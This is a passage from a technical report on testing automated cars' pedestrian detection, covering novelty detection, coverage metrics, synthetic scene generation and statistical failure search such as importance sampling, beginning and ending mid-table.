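| Convolutional, separate signals | 91.3% | 84.6% | 93.9% (9.6%) | 89.7% (10.5%) |
| Depth-wise convolutional | 87.3% | 90.9% | 89.8% (7.0%) | 93.3% (5.5%) |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 92.5% | 89.0% | 93.8% (3.8%) | 92.2% (5.6%) |

Rejection helps because it removes errors more often than correct answers, but it does not need k-means-friendly training. With this distance measure, seven of the ten designs were more accurate when rejection followed ordinary training than when it followed k-means-friendly training.

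The rule also misses many errors. With ordinary training, the standard convolutional network makes about 96 errors per 1,000 samples. The rule rejects about 63 samples, roughly half of which the network had classified correctly, and about 63 errors remain. In these remaining errors, the features lie nearest to the centre of the wrong class, so the rule accepts the network's wrong answer. A car also needs a safe response to a rejected answer, such as slowing down.

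Feature compactness is therefore a reasonable criterion for choosing between otherwise similar networks, but it is weak evidence of how often the chosen network will fail.

### Similar scenes can carry different risks

A group of scenes gives the company an organised sample and a hypothesis that the scenes are alike. It does not show that the detector is equally likely to miss the pedestrian in each scene, because the encoder may not capture a detail that affects detection.

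Suppose a group contains 60 night crossings, and in ten of them the pedestrian wears a dark coat that the detector often misses (invented figures). If the company labels only the crossing nearest the group's centre, the pedestrian in it will probably be wearing a pale coat. If it labels five at random, there is still a 39% chance that none includes a dark coat. A clean result on those five would therefore be weak evidence about the other 55.

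The company can test the hypothesis by labelling more members of the group and comparing miss rates between the group's centre and edge, or between dark and pale clothing. If the rates differ, it should split the group. It should also record how likely each encounter was to be selected, since it needs these probabilities to estimate an overall miss rate from an uneven sample.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

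Wurst distinguishes three overlapping kinds of scenario that a test set should include. Representative scenarios, found by clustering, each stand for a group of similar ones. Unknown scenarios, found by novelty detection, are unlike anything already in the test set. Critical scenarios are dangerous ones, found by measures such as time to collision or hard braking. The company needs all three because a dangerous crossing may be ordinary and an unfamiliar one harmless.

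The simplest novelty score is the distance from a new scene to its k-th nearest neighbour among the known scenes, but it ignores that some regions are more crowded than others. Suppose known daytime crossings typically lie 0.1 apart and known rainy nights 0.5 apart. A new scene 0.5 from its neighbours would be unusual among the daytime crossings but normal among the rainy nights. The local outlier factor accounts for this by dividing the density around the neighbours by the density around the new scene, which gives about 5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

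Reconstruction methods train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, on known scenes only. A large error in the rebuilt version suggests that the scene is new. The method fails if the network generalises too well. In Wurst's example, a network trained on images of the digits 4 and 7 may also reconstruct a 9. The developer must also retrain the network whenever new scenes join the known set.

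Wurst compared such scores on 21,985 small drawings of road layouts, which he generated from map data rather than camera images. He treated motorways as known and rural and city roads as new. The table gives the probability that a new layout receives a higher novelty score than a motorway, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Living streets | Rural roads | All new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.665 | 0.543 | 0.586 |
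| Variation in the angles to neighbours | 0.738 | 0.655 | 0.700 |
| Isolation forest (how easily random splits separate a scene) | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.981 | 0.763 | 0.855 |

The first three methods worked directly on pixels, which are a poor basis for comparing scenes. The isolation forest ranked the layouts almost backwards. Reversing its ranking would give about 0.80, so an engineer who sees such a result should check the sign of the score before rejecting the method. Even the autoencoder had trouble with rural roads, which look more like motorways than city streets do.

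Novelty detection can also be used to look for errors in the output of perception. Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2024), in *Clustering and Anomaly Detection in Embedding Spaces*, used nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives recorded with cameras and a laser scanner. They trained an autoencoder, with a k-means-friendly loss, on the differences between the camera and laser-scanner estimates of the state of surrounding objects. The resulting embeddings were well suited to clustering the differences and finding unusual ones. The method needs no human labels, which makes it attractive for monitoring cars in service, but it can miss errors that both sensors make.

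A follow-up study by Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, needs only one sensor. They trained an encoder on 18,253 object tracks from the nuScenes laser scanner by hiding four time steps of each track and predicting their embeddings. They then copied 3,841 other tracks and added an error of about 5 m/s to the speed at one moment in each copy. An angle-based novelty measure separated altered from normal tracks with a score of 0.877, where 0.5 is chance. The same method scored 0.594 on the raw tracks.

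The embeddings helped, but the false alarms would be a problem in practice. At a setting that flagged 1% of normal tracks, the monitor detected 23.4% of the altered ones. If 1 track in 1,000 contained such an error, then among 100,000 tracks the monitor would detect about 23 of the 100 errors and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The test errors were also artificial and fairly crude. The tracks have two time steps per second, so a jump of 5 m/s implies an acceleration of about 10 m/s², which a simple physical plausibility check might catch. But Fertig and colleagues compared their method only with the same detectors on raw data.

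If perception never detects a pedestrian, there is no track to monitor. To find such cases, the company has to apply novelty detection to embeddings of the images themselves, which can flag an unfamiliar scene even when perception detected no objects.

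## Measuring how much of the operating domain has been tested

Novelty detection finds individual recordings that the tests lack. Manufacturers also need an overall figure, because UN Regulation 185 requires them to state a coverage metric and a target. *SCOUT* (2025), which proposes a tool for checking driving datasets, points out that exposing a system to every possible event is impractical. Coverage measures instead count named conditions, regions of an embedding space, activity inside the network, or the types of scene that cars have met so far.

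According to *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), a coverage measure must never fall when a test is added, whatever it counts. It must also not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known maximum so that a team can tell when to stop.

### Named conditions and their combinations

ODD taxonomies are standard vocabularies for describing where a car may drive. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, point manufacturers to several. One is the British PAS 1883, which covers scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Others are ISO 34503 and the OpenODD format. The company picks the attributes that matter to its detector and divides each into a few values. It might choose these:

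| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Place | Marked crossing, junction, mid-block, bus stop |
| Direction of walking | Towards the car, away, from the left, from the right |
| Clothing | Pale, coloured, dark, reflective |

Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations, so the company's 1,000 encounters could not cover them all even if each had a different combination. Covering every pair of values from two different attributes is more manageable, because there are only 160 such pairs (10 ways to choose two attributes times 16 ways to combine their values).

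Each test has one value for every attribute, so it covers 10 pairs, and covering all 160 pairs takes at least 16 tests. A covering array, which is a list of tests constructed to include every pair, needs exactly 16 here. The tests use each of the 16 combinations of light and weather once, and a formula sets the other three attributes so that no pair of values repeats.

Pairwise coverage is efficient because many failures depend on only one or two conditions, such as dark clothing on an unlit street. It is more likely to miss failures that depend on three. The attributes above allow 640 triples, and the 16 tests include only 160 of them, so a failure on one particular triple has a 75% chance of going undetected. Covering every triple takes 64 tests.

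Each pair also appears only once in the 16 tests. A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in dark clothing on unlit streets would still pass the one relevant test 80% of the time. Pairwise coverage shows that a condition has been tested, but it provides very little information about the miss rate under that condition.

*WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for driving simulators, combines the two levels of detail in one score:

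coverage = α × (weighted average of single-attribute coverage) + (1 − α) × (pairwise coverage)

Suppose the company's tests include all 20 values but only 120 of the 160 pairs. With α = 0.5, the score is 87.5%. The list of missing pairs is far more useful than this score, which doesn't show whether the tests included dark clothing on unlit streets.

The score also depends on where the company draws the boundaries between values. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires good coverage of the domain but leaves these boundaries to other standards or to expert judgement. A company with no recordings of heavy rain could merge the two rain categories and report full coverage. Companies should therefore fix the boundaries before measuring coverage.

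A flat list of attributes doesn't show how conditions depend on each other. Carmakers often use classification trees, which divide inputs into branches of attributes and values. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for tree-like structures and calls for more general models. A probability model could record, for example, that dense fog and strong wind rarely occur together, which could help a company decide whether an untested combination matters.

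Attributes also describe where the car drives but not what it must do there. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) adds 21 behaviours: eight for motorways, eight for cities and five for depots. It combines each behaviour with ODD conditions to produce families of scenarios, and the pass mark can change with the conditions. In its example of a lane change at night in the rain, the minimum safe gap grows by an illustrative 20%. The same approach suits the pedestrian detector, which must find people earlier on a wet road because the car needs longer to stop.

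Shinde and his co-authors, who work at the automated-truck developer Torc Robotics, present their taxonomy as an illustration, and some entries are debatable. For instance, they class avoiding pedestrians at crosswalks as mainly a steering task, although a city car will usually brake. Combining all 21 behaviours with the company's 1,024 combinations of conditions would give 21,504 pairings, so a developer would need to combine conditions selectively. Shinde and his co-authors know of no published metric for how well a set of scenarios covers such behaviours.

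### Tagging the recordings automatically

To count conditions, the company first needs each encounter tagged with its light, weather and so on. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can do this without special training. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on 232 ODD concepts, using ten images per concept, but left out moving objects such as pedestrians.

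GPT-4o found 40% of the concepts when it received them all in one list. Splitting the list among five prompts, each for an "expert" in a subject such as signs or weather, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised recall above 70%. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 36%.

They also tested the models on Mapillary Vistas, a public set of street images with fewer and broader categories.

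| Model | Recall, 232 concepts | Recall, weather only | Recall, Mapillary | Precision, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 97.7% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% | 92.2% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% | 91.4% | 80% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% | 93.7% | 46% |

Ünal and colleagues consider this good enough for offline audits with human oversight, but not for a car that must recognise the limits of its ODD. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The 232-concept test is also incomplete for this purpose. Each image is labelled only with its main concept, so the researchers could not count false tags, and most images show daytime.

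False tags are the greater danger in a coverage count because a single one can mark a condition as tested. Suppose none of the company's 1,000 encounters took place in fog, but the model wrongly tags 1% of them as foggy. The count then shows ten encounters in fog, which could fill most of the 16 pairs that include fog. A person should confirm several encounters for every rare condition before the company marks it as covered. This takes little time because rare conditions have few tags.

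### Coverage in embedding space

Embeddings can reveal gaps in test coverage that named attributes miss because nobody thought to name them, such as a lack of pedestrians behind an unusual type of street furniture.

The simplest measure is the share of clusters that contain at least one test. Suppose the company sorts 100,000 unlabelled encounters into 200 clusters and has tests in 180 of them, so its cluster coverage is 90%. If the other 20 clusters hold 1,500 encounters, the tested clusters account for 98.5% of the encounters. The company should report both figures, because the first gives rare kinds of scene the same weight as common ones, while the second gives rare kinds almost no weight.

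High cluster coverage is easy to achieve. Kim and colleagues grouped the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, into 40 clusters, so 40 images, one from each cluster, scored 100%. But one example is weak evidence about the rest of its cluster. For instance, a cluster of night crossings might include a few pedestrians in dark coats, and testing one image without a dark coat wouldn't show whether the system detects them.

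A second approach avoids cluster boundaries. For each encounter recorded on the road, the software finds the nearest test and measures the distance:

coverage at radius r = share of road encounters with a test within distance r

If 9,700 of 10,000 road encounters have a test within the chosen radius, coverage is 97%, and the other 300 are candidates for labelling.

The radius r is hard to choose. It should be small enough that neighbouring encounters have similar detection distances, where detection distance is how far the pedestrian is from the car when the detector first finds them. This measure is useful because it varies even when there are no misses. The company could instead look for the largest distance at which two labelled encounters still give the same result, but this is a worse guide because when the detector finds almost everyone, nearly all pairs agree, however different they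 are.

Diversity scores measure how spread out the tests are, without reference to road data. Geometric diversity, one such score, is the determinant of the similarity matrix of the tests' embeddings. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity s, it equals 1 − s². Two nearly identical scenes with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and two very different scenes with a similarity of 0.1 score 0.99. Adding a test never raises this determinant, so developers can use the score to compare test sets of equal size but not as a coverage target.

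*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined whether more diverse test sets find more faults. The researchers grouped the images that a network misclassified and treated each group as one fault. They drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and counted the faults in each. Geometric diversity correlated modestly with the number of faults, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.39.

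The same experiments measured how many clusters of ordinary data each test set covered. This number had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults found. The images were small and showed digits and objects, so results for street scenes may differ. Still, the result is a reason not to treat high cluster coverage as evidence that the tests would have found the detector's weaknesses.

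*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes CIT4DNN, a method that combines embeddings with covering arrays. It divides a compressed representation of the images into regions and generates images to cover combinations of those regions. Kim and colleagues report that a related measure, input domain coverage, correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the dimensions of the compressed representation have no names, so a car company can't send a driver out to record a missing combination. It has to generate the image and then check that it is realistic.

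### Coverage inside the network

With conventional software, engineers measure which lines of code their tests execute. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a similar measure for neural networks. A neuron is one unit of the network, which computes a single number from its inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed t in at least one test / all neurons

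Neuron coverage depends strongly on the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. *DeepXplore* ran the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, through three networks and measured coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. Later variants divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many sections the tests reach.

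Surprise adequacy instead compares the network's activity on a test with its activity on the training data. One version, which *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes, estimates how likely the test's activity is, given the training data. Another version uses distances:

surprise = a / b

A test input's surprise is a / b, where a is the distance from the network's activity on that input to its activity on the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of a different class. With a = 0.6 and b = 1.2, the surprise is 0.5. To turn surprise into coverage, engineers choose a lower and an upper limit, divide the range between them into buckets, and calculate the share of buckets that contain at least one test.

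Surprise relies on the detector's own features, so it doesn't reflect anything those features fail to capture. For example, a missed pedestrian in front of a hedge may produce almost the same activity as the hedge alone, and so get a low surprise score.

### Does coverage inside the network track faults?

Early evidence for neuron coverage came largely from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to cause an error. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the search for errors had probably found these faults and that the high coverage was incidental.

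Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard methods of producing adversarial examples to also raise neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera images. Only two of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the success of the attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic, with negative correlations in 44 of the 64 results. None of the networks detects pedestrians, but the findings are a serious problem for generating tests by maximising neuron coverage.

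Later work mostly supports this. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided methods uncover fewer defects than methods that search for errors directly. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* counts 19 empirical studies up to May 2025 and calls the evidence linking coverage to network quality generally discouraging.

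Two studies in that survey found that surprise coverage tracked errors more closely than neuron coverage did, one of them on natural images. However, neuron coverage rose when a test set contained more kinds of object, while surprise coverage hardly changed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found mostly no significant correlation between either measure and faults. Most research in this field uses small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it isn't safe to assume that these results hold for a detector in traffic.

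Newer measures also have problems. Neural coverage (2023) adds up how much each neuron's output varies and how much the outputs vary together. Kim and colleagues show that this score can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors propose ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4%.

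Kim and colleagues also partly defend coverage. They argue that a good coverage measure need not track faults closely, because a small set of very hard cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary situations untested. This is a fair point, and it applies to ODD coverage too. But engineers can fill a gap in ODD coverage, for example by recording more pedestrians in fog, whereas an inactive neuron doesn't correspond to any scene they could record. The company should therefore leave neuron coverage out of its target and use surprise, if at all, to decide which recordings to label first.

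### Estimating what nobody has seen

All these measures compare the tests with a list or with existing recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes how de Gelder and colleagues distinguish between how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover and how much of the recorded driving the catalogue of scenario types describes. The second measure is a useful check on the catalogue, which is incomplete if, say, 3% of the driving fits none of its types. But neither measure accounts for types of scene that the cars have not yet encountered.

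The Good-Turing estimate addresses this with a surprisingly simple formula:

probability that the next clip shows an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / clips sampled

Suppose the company samples 10,000 clips and finds 50 types that occur only once. The estimated probability that the next clip will be of an unseen type is then 50/10,000, or 0.5%. This is because each of those 50 clips would be of an unseen type if the sample contained only the other 9,999. Their share of the sample therefore estimates how often a new clip will be of an unseen type.

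If another 25 types occur exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.7%.

Even 0.5% is a lot, because the company's limit is one miss per 10,000 encounters. Assuming each clip shows one encounter, a detector that missed just 2% of pedestrians in scenes of unseen types would reach that limit from those scenes alone, since 0.5% × 2% = 0.01%.

Hauer and colleagues (2019) treat the question of when a developer has probably seen every scenario type as the coupon collector's problem, in which somebody buys packets with random coupons until the set is complete. If there are 100 equally common types, about 760 clips give a 95% chance of seeing them all. In real traffic, some types are much rarer than others, and the number of clips needed depends mainly on the rarest. A type that appears in 1 clip in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clips for a 95% chance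 of being seen at least once.

The developer must therefore assume a frequency for the rarest relevant type, which cannot be determined from the data. Good-Turing estimation avoids this assumption, but it estimates only the total probability of unseen types, not how many there are or how dangerous they might be.

Both methods also depend on what the company calls a type. The following invented figures describe the same 10,000 clips.

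| Definition of a type | Types found | Types seen once | Estimated unseen probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| All five attributes | 600 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Five attributes and the vehicles parked nearby | 4,000 | 1,800 | 18% |

The 0% in the top row reflects only how coarse the light and weather categories are. A useful definition separates scenes that the detector might handle differently and groups scenes that it handles alike. The company can learn which scenes belong together only by testing the detector.

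Sampling matters just as much, because both methods assume that clips are independent. If a car encounters a street festival once but records 12 clips of it, the festival no longer counts as a type seen once, so the estimate is too low. The company should instead count the types that appear on only one drive and divide by the number of drives, which estimates how many new types to expect on the next drive. If all the drives were in summer, the estimate does not apply to snow. The cars must also save clips whether or not the detector found a pedestrian in them.

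### Setting a target and ranking the gaps

No single measure is enough for the company, but it can combine several in one procedure.

1. Fix the attributes, the boundaries between values and the impossible combinations before counting, and record the reasons.
2. Set a minimum number of tests for every possible pair. Repeating the 16-test plan 30 times, with different people and streets, takes 480 encounters and gives every pair 30 tests. If the detector misses nobody, this rules out a miss rate above 9.5% for each pair, at 95% confidence.
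3. Tag the encounters automatically, and have a person confirm the tags for rare conditions.
4. Find the road encounters furthest from any test in embedding space, and look at them. If they share a feature that no attribute describes, add the attribute and count again.
5. Estimate how often new types appear, drive by drive, and publish the definition of a type with the result.
6. Report the gaps as a list, ranked by exposure and severity.

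Ciuffo and colleagues recommend a similar order of work. The developer first generates scenarios by combining descriptors, and only then considers how frequent and severe they are. Every scenario stays in the analysis, even if the developer later marks it as implausible or not serious. This makes it harder for a team to drop an awkward scenario without anyone noticing.

To rank the conditions, the company can multiply three numbers for each one: its share of encounters, the highest miss rate that the tests have not ruled out, and the relative harm of a miss. The table applies this to the 1,000 encounters, assuming that the detector missed nobody. The inputs are all invented, and the harm figures assume that cars drive faster at night, when the streets are emptier.

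| Condition | Share of encounters on the road | Tests | Miss rate not ruled out | Relative harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 72% | 680 | 0.44% | 1 | 0.32 |
| Day, rain | 12% | 120 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Night, lit street | 12% | 160 | 1.9% | 2 | 0.45 |
| Night, unlit street | 3.5% | 40 | 7.2% | 2 | 0.51 |
| Night, fog | 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 2 | 1.00 |

Fog at night has the highest priority, although it makes up only 1 encounter in 200, because the company has no evidence about it. Thirty such encounters without a miss would cut its priority to about 0.1, while 30 more on dry days would change almost nothing. The priorities help the company decide what to test next, but their sum is not a bound on the overall miss rate.

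The shares have to come from an unbiased sample of driving. The 480 planned encounters include far more fog and unlit streets than ordinary driving does, so the company can't use them to estimate exposure.

If the company cannot collect enough encounters in fog, it can remove fog from the ODD. The car must then recognise fog reliably and respond safely, and the company has to test that too.

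## Generating scenes that the recordings lack

Suppose the company needs a scene of a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk but has no recording of one. Waiting for this to happen on the road would be unethical. The company can stage the scene, alter an existing image, simulate the street, reconstruct a recorded street and add the child, or generate the video with a learned model. Each method has to produce sensor data that the detector responds to as it would to real data, and labels that give the child's true position.

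This scene also needs its own pass mark. The company's main claim requires detection before the car is within 48 metres, but a child who appears 20 metres ahead was still hidden at that distance. The company could instead require detection within a set time of the child becoming visible. If that limit were 0.4 seconds (an invented figure), a car at 50 km/h would travel 5.6 metres in that time.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways artificial scenes can mislead. They create false confidence when the simulator is easier than reality and hides failures. They create false alarms when engineers investigate failures that exist only in the simulator. False confidence is the greater danger in a safety case.

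### Staged tests and altered images

On a test track, a motorised platform can pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked car. The car's own camera records the scene, and positioning equipment on the car and platform supplies the labels. The images are real, but the dummy moves stiffly, wears the same clothes every time and always appears against a test track. If the detector finds the dummy in 60 out of 60 runs, the company can rule out a miss rate above 4.9% at 95% confidence, but only for that dummy on that track.

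Mixed reality adds virtual objects to the sensor data of a moving physical vehicle, so testers don't need to build a dummy for every case. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared it with pure simulation and real driving. Camera images from pure simulation matched real ones poorly, and mixed reality came closer on every measure. The virtual objects lined up well near the centre of the image but much worse towards the sides, where a child stepping off the kerb first appears. The objects in the study were 40 to 120 cm from the vehicle, so the results may not apply to a full-sized car.

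Altering recorded images is cheaper. An engineer can paste a child into a photograph of a street, or darken a daytime image until it resembles dusk. The engineer chooses where to paste the child, so the label is known. Typical faults in pasted images are a missing shadow, a hard outline around the child, and light from the wrong direction. A detector may find the pasted child by its outline, which would give false confidence in its ability to detect real children. A darkened image lacks the sensor noise and headlight glare of a real dusk recording.

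### Simulated and reconstructed streets

A conventional simulator such as CARLA holds a three-dimensional model of the street. It moves the road users, calculates how light reaches a virtual camera and reads the labels directly from the model. The company can change the child's height, clothing and starting point one at a time, which no recording allows. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) traces the remaining gap between synthetic and real images to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background complexity and scene composition.

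A simulator's perfect labels can also distort a detector's score. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), a study of lidar data, found that CARLA's boxes, unlike those in real datasets, stay the same size however much of an object the sensor can see. Suppose a parked car hides a child below the chest, and the simulator draws a box 100 pixels tall around the child's whole body. A detector that boxes only the visible 45 pixels gets an IoU of 0.45, so the child counts as missed at the usual threshold of 0.5. In the same study, a detector trained on real lidar data had trouble with the harder vehicles in simulated scenes.

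Reconstruction starts from a recording of a real drive. In Gaussian splatting, the most common current method, software represents the street as a very large number of coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until images rendered from them match the recorded ones. An engineer can then move the camera, remove a car or insert a child, and the labels move with the objects. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines reconstruction with the CARLA simulator by turning a recorded drive into a CARLA scenario and rendering the camera's view with Gaussian splatting.

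The renders get worse as the virtual camera moves away from the recorded path. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*, measured this on ten street recordings. Their system, GenRe+, renders views from three metres to the side, repairs them with an image-generating network and transfers the repairs into the three-dimensional scene. They scored the images with FID, which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike.

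They also tested the effect on perception. They rebuilt each scene from the front camera alone, rendered it from the front-left camera's position, and ran the same detector on the render and on the real image from that camera. Recall in the table is the share of detections on real images that reappeared in the renders.

| Method | FID, 1 m to the side | FID, 3 m | FID, 5 m | Recall | Time per scene |
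|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian splatting | 82.6 | 169.7 | 231.7 | 0.376 | 41.9 min |
| Difix3D | 60.3 | 102.2 | 167.3 | 0.434 | 35.3 min |
| GenRe+ | 60.7 | 88.0 | 114.2 | 0.607 | 2.8 min |

GenRe+ is clearly the best of the three, but roughly four in ten detections still disappeared. The test is demanding because the camera changes, and a render from near the recorded path would do better. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) ran driving software on 50 reconstructed clips of following and cut-in manoeuvres. It concluded from the drift in the car's path that rendered sensor data could replace recorded perception results.

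Che and colleagues acknowledge that heavily hidden regions remain poorly constrained. That is a serious weakness for the child at dusk, because the recording car captured little of the gap between two parked cars. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) also showed that a detector trained on real images missed even nearby cars when the rendering quality fell. Its remedy was to fine-tune the detector on degraded images. A company that does this has to install the fine-tuned version in its cars, since otherwise it has tested a different network from the one it deploys.

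### Generative world models

A world model learns from recorded driving to predict the next frames of video, given the frames so far and the car's actions. It can generate video of a street nobody has filmed. Developers often guide it with a layout of lanes and boxes marking objects, then use the boxes as labels. If the model fails to draw a child where a box marks one, the detector is wrongly scored as having missed the child.

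*DriveCtrl* (2026) uses a video generator more cautiously, to make simulator video look photorealistic while keeping the simulator's labels for every frame. The paper also points out that FID and its equivalent for video do not measure whether a scene is plausible.

A perception model trained only on video generated with *InstaDrive* (2026) reached 92.69% of the accuracy of one trained on real data. This is good evidence that the videos are useful for training, but much weaker evidence that they are useful for testing. Training averages over many images and can tolerate some bad ones, whereas a test for rare misses depends on individual images being right.

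World models can also be wrong about how a scene responds to the car's actions. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better-looking video followed commanded actions less well. World models learn mostly from human drivers, who rarely do anything reckless, so they have little basis for predicting what happens when a car brakes late or not at all. This matters a great deal if the car's braking is supposed to change what the camera sees next, and less if the company only plays the detector a fixed video of an approach to the child.

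Reconstruction with a carefully modelled child is probably the best source of varied images to fill the company's gap, with track tests as a check. World models are more useful for suggesting scenes to stage.

### Searching for failures

Once the company can generate the scene, it has to choose which versions to run. Random sampling draws the child's speed, the light, the clothing and the size of the gap according to their estimated frequencies on the road. This gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate, but most runs are uneventful.

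Optimisation uses each result to choose the next run. The software might score a run by how long the detector takes to find the child, keep the slowest cases, change them slightly and repeat. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) found this substantially more effective than random search at exposing failures in models that interpret images of a car's interior.

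Many of the failures may be near-copies. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of scenarios in which only 4 were distinct and another 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving. A failure count is therefore of little use unless someone has removed the duplicates.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for failures that are also likely. A reinforcement-learning agent adds a disturbance at each time step, such as an error in another vehicle's measured position. It receives the following rewards:

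- log p(a) at each step, where p(a) is the probability density of disturbance a;
- 0 if the run ends in a collision;
- −α − c × d if it ends without one, where d is the closest distance between the vehicles, and α and c are constants.

The final penalty pushes the agent towards collisions, and the first term steers it towards ordinary disturbances. The balance between them depends on α and c, which engineers choose.

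### From failures found to a failure rate

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which looks for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure. If the system fails in 90% of the runs in an adversarial search, the company can't treat 90% as the failure rate on the road unless it corrects for how the search chose its samples.

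Importance sampling makes this correction. The software deliberately draws difficult scenes too often, then gives each result a smaller weight:

estimated miss rate = (1/n) × Σ missᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and missᵢ is 1 if the detector misses the child in run i and 0 otherwise. The scene in run i has probability p(xᵢ) on the road and q(xᵢ) in the test. In the following invented case, the company runs 1,000 scenes and oversamples poor light.

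| Light | Share on the road (p) | Share in the test (q) | Weight (p/q) | Runs | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dusk | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | 300 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Nearly dark | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 50 | 1.0 |

The raw miss rate is 53/1,000, or 5.3%. The weighted rate is 1.9/1,000, or 0.19%, with an estimated standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Random sampling would need roughly 6,600 runs to match that standard error.

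That precision is partly illusory, because a single miss in bright dusk would add 4.5 weighted misses and raise the estimate from 0.19% to 0.64%. The 200 runs there had no misses, but that rules out only miss rates above 1.5%. Bright dusk makes up 90% of the exposure, so the true overall rate could still exceed 1%. Importance sampling works well when the engineer has guessed correctly where the failures are. Otherwise it can badly understate the uncertainty, and if q is zero anywhere that failures occur, the estimate omits those failures.

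The method also needs road frequencies for p, and it measures the miss rate only in the simulator. Betschinske and colleagues suggest that similar weighting could quantify the benefit of real test drives planned around difficult conditions, which would avoid relying on a simulated miss rate.

An alternative, subset simulation, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one run in ten brings the car within 5 metres of the child, one in ten of those within 2 metres, and one in ten of those into contact, the collision probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use such techniques but report difficulty when a scenario has many parameters.

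### An experiment with perception errors

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in Torc Robotics' commercial automated-truck software. In a simulated motorway scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. At each time step the test adds an error to that vehicle's perceived position, and a run fails if the two vehicles collide.

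The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The standard deviation of the lengthwise error is 0.02x + 1 metres, where x is the distance ahead, so it is 2 metres at 50 metres. The sideways error has a smaller standard deviation of 0.00625y + 0.2 metres, where y is the sideways distance. These values are a specification for the perception system. The researchers did not measure them on a real sensor.

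One study compared random sampling, adaptive stress testing (AST) and diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. AST and DiFS each trained for 1,000 runs before the evaluation shown here.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
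|---|---|---|---|---|
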